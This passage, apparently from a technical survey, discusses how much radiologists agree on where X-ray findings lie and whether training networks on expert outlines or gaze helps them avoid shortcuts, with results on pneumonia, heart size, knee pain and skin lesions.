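The outlines drawn by the two groups of radiologists overlapped most for enlarged hearts, at 0.720. Agreement was much better when the second group had to pick only the most representative point of a finding. For four of the ten findings, including enlarged hearts and devices such as pacemakers, that point fell inside the reference outline more than 90% of the time. Radiologists therefore often agree on where a finding is but draw its edges differently, although a single point is a lenient test for something as large as a heart. Saporta and colleagues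 suggest that radiologists disagree because findings are hard to tell apart without clinical information, the edges are partly a matter of discretion, and institutions teach them differently.

A network trained only on labels matched the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did for two of the ten findings. One was consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. On X-rays where the network detected consolidation, the overlap of its attributions with the reference outlines was 56% higher than the radiologists'. But on average over all ten findings, the network's overlap was 27% lower.

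In practice, radiologists also have to decide what is there. For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had five chest radiologists read the same 59 X-rays and draw an ellipse around each abnormality. The radiologists then discussed some of their disagreements and read another 50. The table shows how well they agreed on whether a finding was present, measured with a version of kappa for several annotators, and how much their ellipses overlapped.

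| What they marked | Kappa for presence, after discussion | Overlap, before discussion | Overlap, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the heart and lungs | – | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consolidation | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The overlap figures include only radiologists who reported the finding, so they leave out disagreement about whether there was anything to mark. Two ellipses of equal size with an overlap of 0.37 each cover 54% of the other. If one radiologist's ellipse becomes the target of an explanation loss, the model is trained to ignore nearly half of what a colleague would have marked. Discussion made little difference to the overlap for consolidation, and the increases for the last two findings may be partly due to chance because the second set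 of X-rays was different.

### Where radiologists look

Radiologists' eye movements agree moderately. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) analysed 41 X-rays that five radiologists had each read, and found average correlations between their gaze paths of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. The radiologists looked longest at the middle of the image, where the heart and lungs are.

Much of this agreement may come from a routine that radiologists apply to any chest X-ray. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) tested whether each radiologist's gaze map was more similar to the other radiologists' average map or to a general bias towards the centre. A score of zero would mean it was equally similar to both. Over 91 X-rays, the score was 0.028 (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.055), so the other radiologists' average map was only a slightly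 better match.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared each gaze map with the ellipses the radiologist drew around abnormalities in the same reading, and found an average correlation of 0.380. When they replaced the gaze map with the average gaze over all the X-rays, shifted to fit the position of the patient's chest, the correlation was still 0.326. Gaze contains some information about the particular patient, but most of its match with the abnormalities comes from where radiologists usually look.

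The radiologists dictated a report as they looked, and their eyes were most often inside an abnormality's ellipse about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned it. Keeping only fixations from around that time might give a better training target than averaging gaze over the whole reading, for the same reason that late gaze was more informative in visual question answering.

### Penalising whatever lies outside the mask

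Viviano and colleagues used masks to test a common assumption, that a network generalises poorly because it looks in the wrong places and will improve once it looks in the right ones. Their own method, ActDiff, shows the network each image twice. One copy is intact, and in the other the pixels outside the mask are in random order. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\big\|\,o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\,\big\|_2$$

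where *o* is the list of numbers with which the network summarises an image just before it answers. If the two summaries are the same, the arrangement of pixels outside the mask made no difference to the answer. ActDiff therefore doesn't use attributions at all. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two kinds of summary apart and trains the first to prevent it.

Another method, GradMask, works directly on attributions. Like Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty, it penalises sensitivity outside the mask, but it measures the sensitivity of the gap between the two classes' scores. Viviano and colleagues tested both methods. As a control, they trained a network only on the scrambled copies and tested it on intact images.

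The first experiment used artificial pictures that contained either one cross or two. In training, the position of a small box in the bottom left or right corner also indicated the number of crosses, but in the test the corners were swapped. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got essentially every test picture wrong. ActDiff and the adversarial method learned to count the crosses. GradMask and Ross and colleagues' penalty trained unstably and never did as well, but they stopped the network from relying on the box. Across training runs, networks whose attributions overlapped more with the crosses also generalised better.

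The control network, trained on scrambled copies, was an exception even here. Its training images contained no intact box, so it could not have learned to use one, and it generalised well. Its attributions on intact test pictures still highlighted the box.

### Pneumonia and a planted shortcut

For a test on real images, Viviano and colleagues used chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia. An X-ray beam can pass through the chest from the front or the back, and the two views look different. In the training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and this relation was reversed in the test images.

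The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the overlap between the network's gradients and the boxes. The last column comes from networks trained and tested on images in which the view was unrelated to pneumonia. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | AUC, with shortcut | Overlap with boxes, with shortcut | AUC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
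| Scrambled copies only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network did far worse than guessing because it had learned to rely on the view, which now pointed to the wrong answer. ActDiff raised its AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its attributions moved no closer to the boxes. When measured with two other attribution methods, the overlap roughly halved, from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.08 to 0.04. GradMask moved the gradients closer to the boxes than any other method, but it performed only as well as guessing.

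Low overlap may come from the attribution method rather than the network. Saporta and colleagues point out that a good model with a bad attribution method produces the same poor heat map as a bad model with a good one. One of the three attribution methods here covers parts of the image, so it is close to a removal test. That makes it less likely that ActDiff's network relied on the boxed areas without the heat maps showing it, but doesn't rule it out.

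It is also doubtful that the boxes caused ActDiff's improvement. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues extended the search for λ to much smaller values. With the shortcut, the search selected a λ of about one trillionth, and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. Without the shortcut, an even smaller λ gave 0.61, about the same as before. They suspect that the small boxes make the penalty powerful even when λ is tiny. But unless the distance between the two summaries was enormous, a penalty multiplied by a trillionth should have almost no effect. Something else in the training may have caused the improvement, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights and was nearly 600 times lower than for the ordinary network. Training ActDiff with boxes from other patients would directly test whether the boxes matter, much as random maps did in visual question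 answering.

Healthy X-rays have no pneumonia to draw a box around. If a method scrambles all of a healthy image but leaves part of a diseased one intact, the network can learn that any recognisable anatomy means pneumonia. This might explain why training on scrambled copies gave an AUC of 0.50 on ordinary X-rays, and the same problem would affect ActDiff.

### Heart size, and the cost of a mask without a shortcut

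When there was no shortcut to remove, no method improved on ordinary training for pneumonia. GradMask and Ross and colleagues' penalty each lowered performance by about 0.01, but ActDiff lowered it by 0.16 and the adversarial method by 0.11. X-rays presumably contain evidence about pneumonia outside the boxes, and these methods discouraged the network from using it.

A second experiment, on recognising enlarged hearts, combined X-rays from two medical centres. In the training data, 90% of one class came from one centre, and the test data reversed this. Networks trained on such mixtures often rely on the shoulders, which look different at different centres. Viviano and colleagues therefore used a circle that cut off the edges of the picture. They designed the circle themselves, so this experiment doesn't measure how well experts mark a heart.

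The gains here were smaller, and two of them did come with better attributions. ActDiff raised AUC from 0.70 to 0.73 and overlap with the circle from 0.40 to 0.62, while GradMask reached 0.74 and 0.57. Training on scrambled copies gave the best AUC, 0.77, but slightly lowered the overlap. Without a shortcut in the data, ActDiff's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.63, with large differences between runs. It returned to 0.93 when the search could set λ to nearly zero, which effectively turns the penalty off.

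The main experiments avoided the usual difficulty of choosing λ because the validation images had the same reversed relation as the test images. When Viviano and colleagues repeated the experiments with validation images that shared the shortcut and with λ fixed at 1, every method did worse than guessing on pneumonia, with AUCs between 0.33 and 0.43. GradMask and training on scrambled copies still helped on heart size. The researchers recommend taking validation images from a different environment, such as another hospital, because this doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

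They also give two reasons why an accurate mask may fail. First, a shortcut can lie inside the mask. In the pneumonia test, the two views differed across the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso, so the radiologists' boxes contained some of the shortcut. Second, a network that has learned to detect a pattern inside the mask may respond to a similar pattern outside it in a new image. Viviano and colleagues caution that they tested small samples with unusually strong shortcuts, so attributions and generalisation may be more closely related elsewhere. Their results are still good evidence against judging a medical network by whether its heat map covers the places a doctor would mark.

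### Training on radiologists' gaze

Recording gaze takes less of a radiologist's time than drawing outlines, so several groups have trained networks on gaze data. An early dataset by Saab and colleagues (2021) records where people looked as they searched 1,170 X-rays for air outside the lung. *Follow My Eye* (2022) compares three kinds of network trained with and without gaze, and reports that all three classified images better with it. With 400 training images and 100 gaze maps, the benefit became clear only after ten passes through the data, when a network trained on so few images without gaze would start to memorise them.

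*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) compared readers. Five radiologists and three residents (doctors still in training) had read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times each. For each reading, the researchers made a copy of the X-ray and blacked out whatever the reader had not looked at. They trained networks on these copies, then froze all but the final part and trained that part on intact X-rays. The networks had to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) in a separate collection of 2,897 X-rays.

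The table gives the average change compared with the same networks without gaze, in percentage points, over seven architectures with ten runs each.

| Source of gaze | Blacked-out copies | Change in F1 | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | 680–720 | +1.87 | +1.60 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | +5.85 | +4.70 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.39 | +4.33 |
| Four radiologists, one resident | 3,541 | +5.33 | +4.12 |
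| All eight | 5,685 | +7.47 | +5.90 |

After correction for the number of tests, every group's gaze produced a significant gain on both measures, but a single reader's gaze did not. Pooling may help because each reader looks at places that others miss. One reader looked at 20.6% of the picture on average, and two readers' areas overlapped by 0.411, which is well above the 0.11 or so expected for two random areas of that size but far from complete overlap.

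However, more readers also meant more training images, and Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects. Training on 700 copies drawn from all eight readers would separate them. More copies did not always help, since training on three residents' copies worked at least as well as training on five radiologists' copies, of which there were two thirds more. That comparison also gives no evidence that fully qualified radiologists provide better targets than residents, although it involves only one group of each.

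The comparison with training without gaze data also doesn't show whether it mattered where the experts looked. Viviano and colleagues mention that researchers already hide random parts of training images to stop networks from depending on any one feature, so masking might have an effect regardless of which parts are hidden. Masks shuffled between patients would be a better control.

The benefit of training on gaze did not carry over to every new dataset. Kittisut and colleagues tested the trained networks, without further training, on two outside collections with simpler labels. On one collection, training on gaze from any of the four groups raised AUC, by 1.93 to 4.24 points. On the other, no group's gaze made a significant difference, and training on a single reader's gaze lowered AUC by 1.40 points. The type of network mattered even more. When trained on gaze from all eight readers, four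 of the five convolutional networks gained 10.4 to 14.8 F1 points, while one transformer did not change and the other got worse on every measure.

Some of the gaze data may also not reflect human judgment alone. The recordings came from a study of AI assistance, and apparently nearly half were made while readers had an AI system's help. With that help, one reader looked at only 10.3% of the picture, half as much as without it. The researchers removed the AI system's overlays from the images, but they could not remove its influence on where people had looked.

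### Pain that the standard signs do not explain

Comparing experts' annotations shows where they disagree, but not what evidence they all left out. Some of that evidence is impossible to outline. For example, Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists recognise air outside the lung partly by the lack of normal lung tissue near the edge of the chest. Experts may also leave out a sign because nobody has taught them that it matters.

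Knee X-rays provide the best evidence of this second kind of omission. Doctors grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients, and the gap remains large among patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, worsens their pain, or the grade omits something inside the knee that causes it.

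To find out, US researchers trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported, using X-rays from 2,877 people who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. They then tested it on another 1,295 people. The network's prediction serves as an alternative measure of severity, because it summarises whatever in the X-ray is associated with pain. The researchers fitted the equation

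$$\text{pain}_i = a + b\,\text{group}_i + c\,\text{severity}_i + e_i$$

where *group* is 1 for patients in the disadvantaged group and 0 for the rest, and *b* is the difference in pain that remains between patients with equally severe knees. The table gives the size of that difference on a 100-point pain scale.

| Comparison | No adjustment for severity | Adjusted for standard grade | Adjusted for network's prediction |
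|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap (confidence interval 3% to 16%), and the network's prediction accounted for 43% (33% to 56%). The gap also persisted when the researchers adjusted for another X-ray measure and, in patients who had MRI scans, for radiologists' readings of those scans.

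The researchers tested several more mundane explanations for this result. The network gives a finer score than a five-point grade, but its advantage remained when they sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the grades. They found no sign that it relied on marks on the image, body weight or the clinic where the patient had enrolled. Hiding part of the image affected its predictions mainly when the hidden part was the knee being assessed.

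The most serious alternative explanation is that the network recognised race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients. It must have learned more than that, because it still predicted pain better than the standard grade within each racial group. Some of the 43% could still come from recognising race, but another experiment limits how much. A network trained without any Black patients couldn't have learned to associate them with pain, and it still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, or roughly 21%. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the standard grade on average. The difference between the two results might come from recognising race, or from signs that are more common in Black patients' knees.

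Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation and the standard grade 10%. Nobody knows which features of the knee the network used, and the researchers had not yet tested it on patients from a separate study.

No radiologist marked evidence in this experiment, so it bears only indirectly on evidence annotations. The standard grade and 18 other graded signs, such as bony growths and narrowing of the joint, together accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. A network confined to those signs would have lost the other 27%. If radiologists had outlined the signs and an explanation loss had penalised sensitivity to anything outside the outlines, the network would probably have explained less of the gap, while its attributions would have looked more medically sensible. A looser mask around the whole joint would have done less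 harm. Even a tight mask would let the unknown signs through if they lie in the same places as the known ones, for instance in the texture of the bone.

The researchers used expert knowledge as extra labels, training the network to predict the 19 graded signs along with the pain score. This trained it to detect what radiologists look for without preventing it from using anything else. Including the pain score mattered because training a network to predict only the radiologists' grade would not have pushed it to find what the grade leaves out, regardless of what anyone had marked.

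Pathologists grade breast cancer by the appearance of the cancer cells. In 2011 Andrew Beck and colleagues described C-Path, a program that also measured the surrounding connective tissue. Features of that tissue were more strongly associated with survival than features of the cancer itself. An explanation loss based on outlines of the cancer would have trained a model to ignore the connective tissue.

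### Marking what is irrelevant

When experts mark only what they know to be irrelevant, they claim much less than when they mark what is relevant, because they don't rule out signs that nobody has discovered yet. For example, some photographs of harmless skin spots include brightly coloured patches stuck to the skin, and a network can learn that a patch means no cancer. A dermatologist can say that a patch isn't a sign of skin cancer without knowing every sign that is. Rieger and colleagues trained a network to disregard the patches, which left it free to use the rest of the skin.

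People should also agree more on such marks. The radiologists in the REFLACX study could hardly agree on where fluid in the lungs was, but their boxes around the heart and lungs overlapped by 0.92, so they agreed closely on which parts of the picture lay outside the chest. Radiologists in Saporta and colleagues' study rarely missed a pacemaker or a tube. A network can use a tube as a shortcut if doctors insert it to treat the condition the network is supposed to detect.

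This approach works only for shortcuts that someone has noticed and that occupy a specific part of the image. The view in the pneumonia test changed the whole X-ray, so no one could have outlined it. The approach can also fail if people mark too much as irrelevant. A network can use a shoulder to identify which hospital took the X-ray, but in another task the shoulder might contain a fracture. Coloured patches are easier to judge because researchers can paint skin over one and see whether the network's answer changes.
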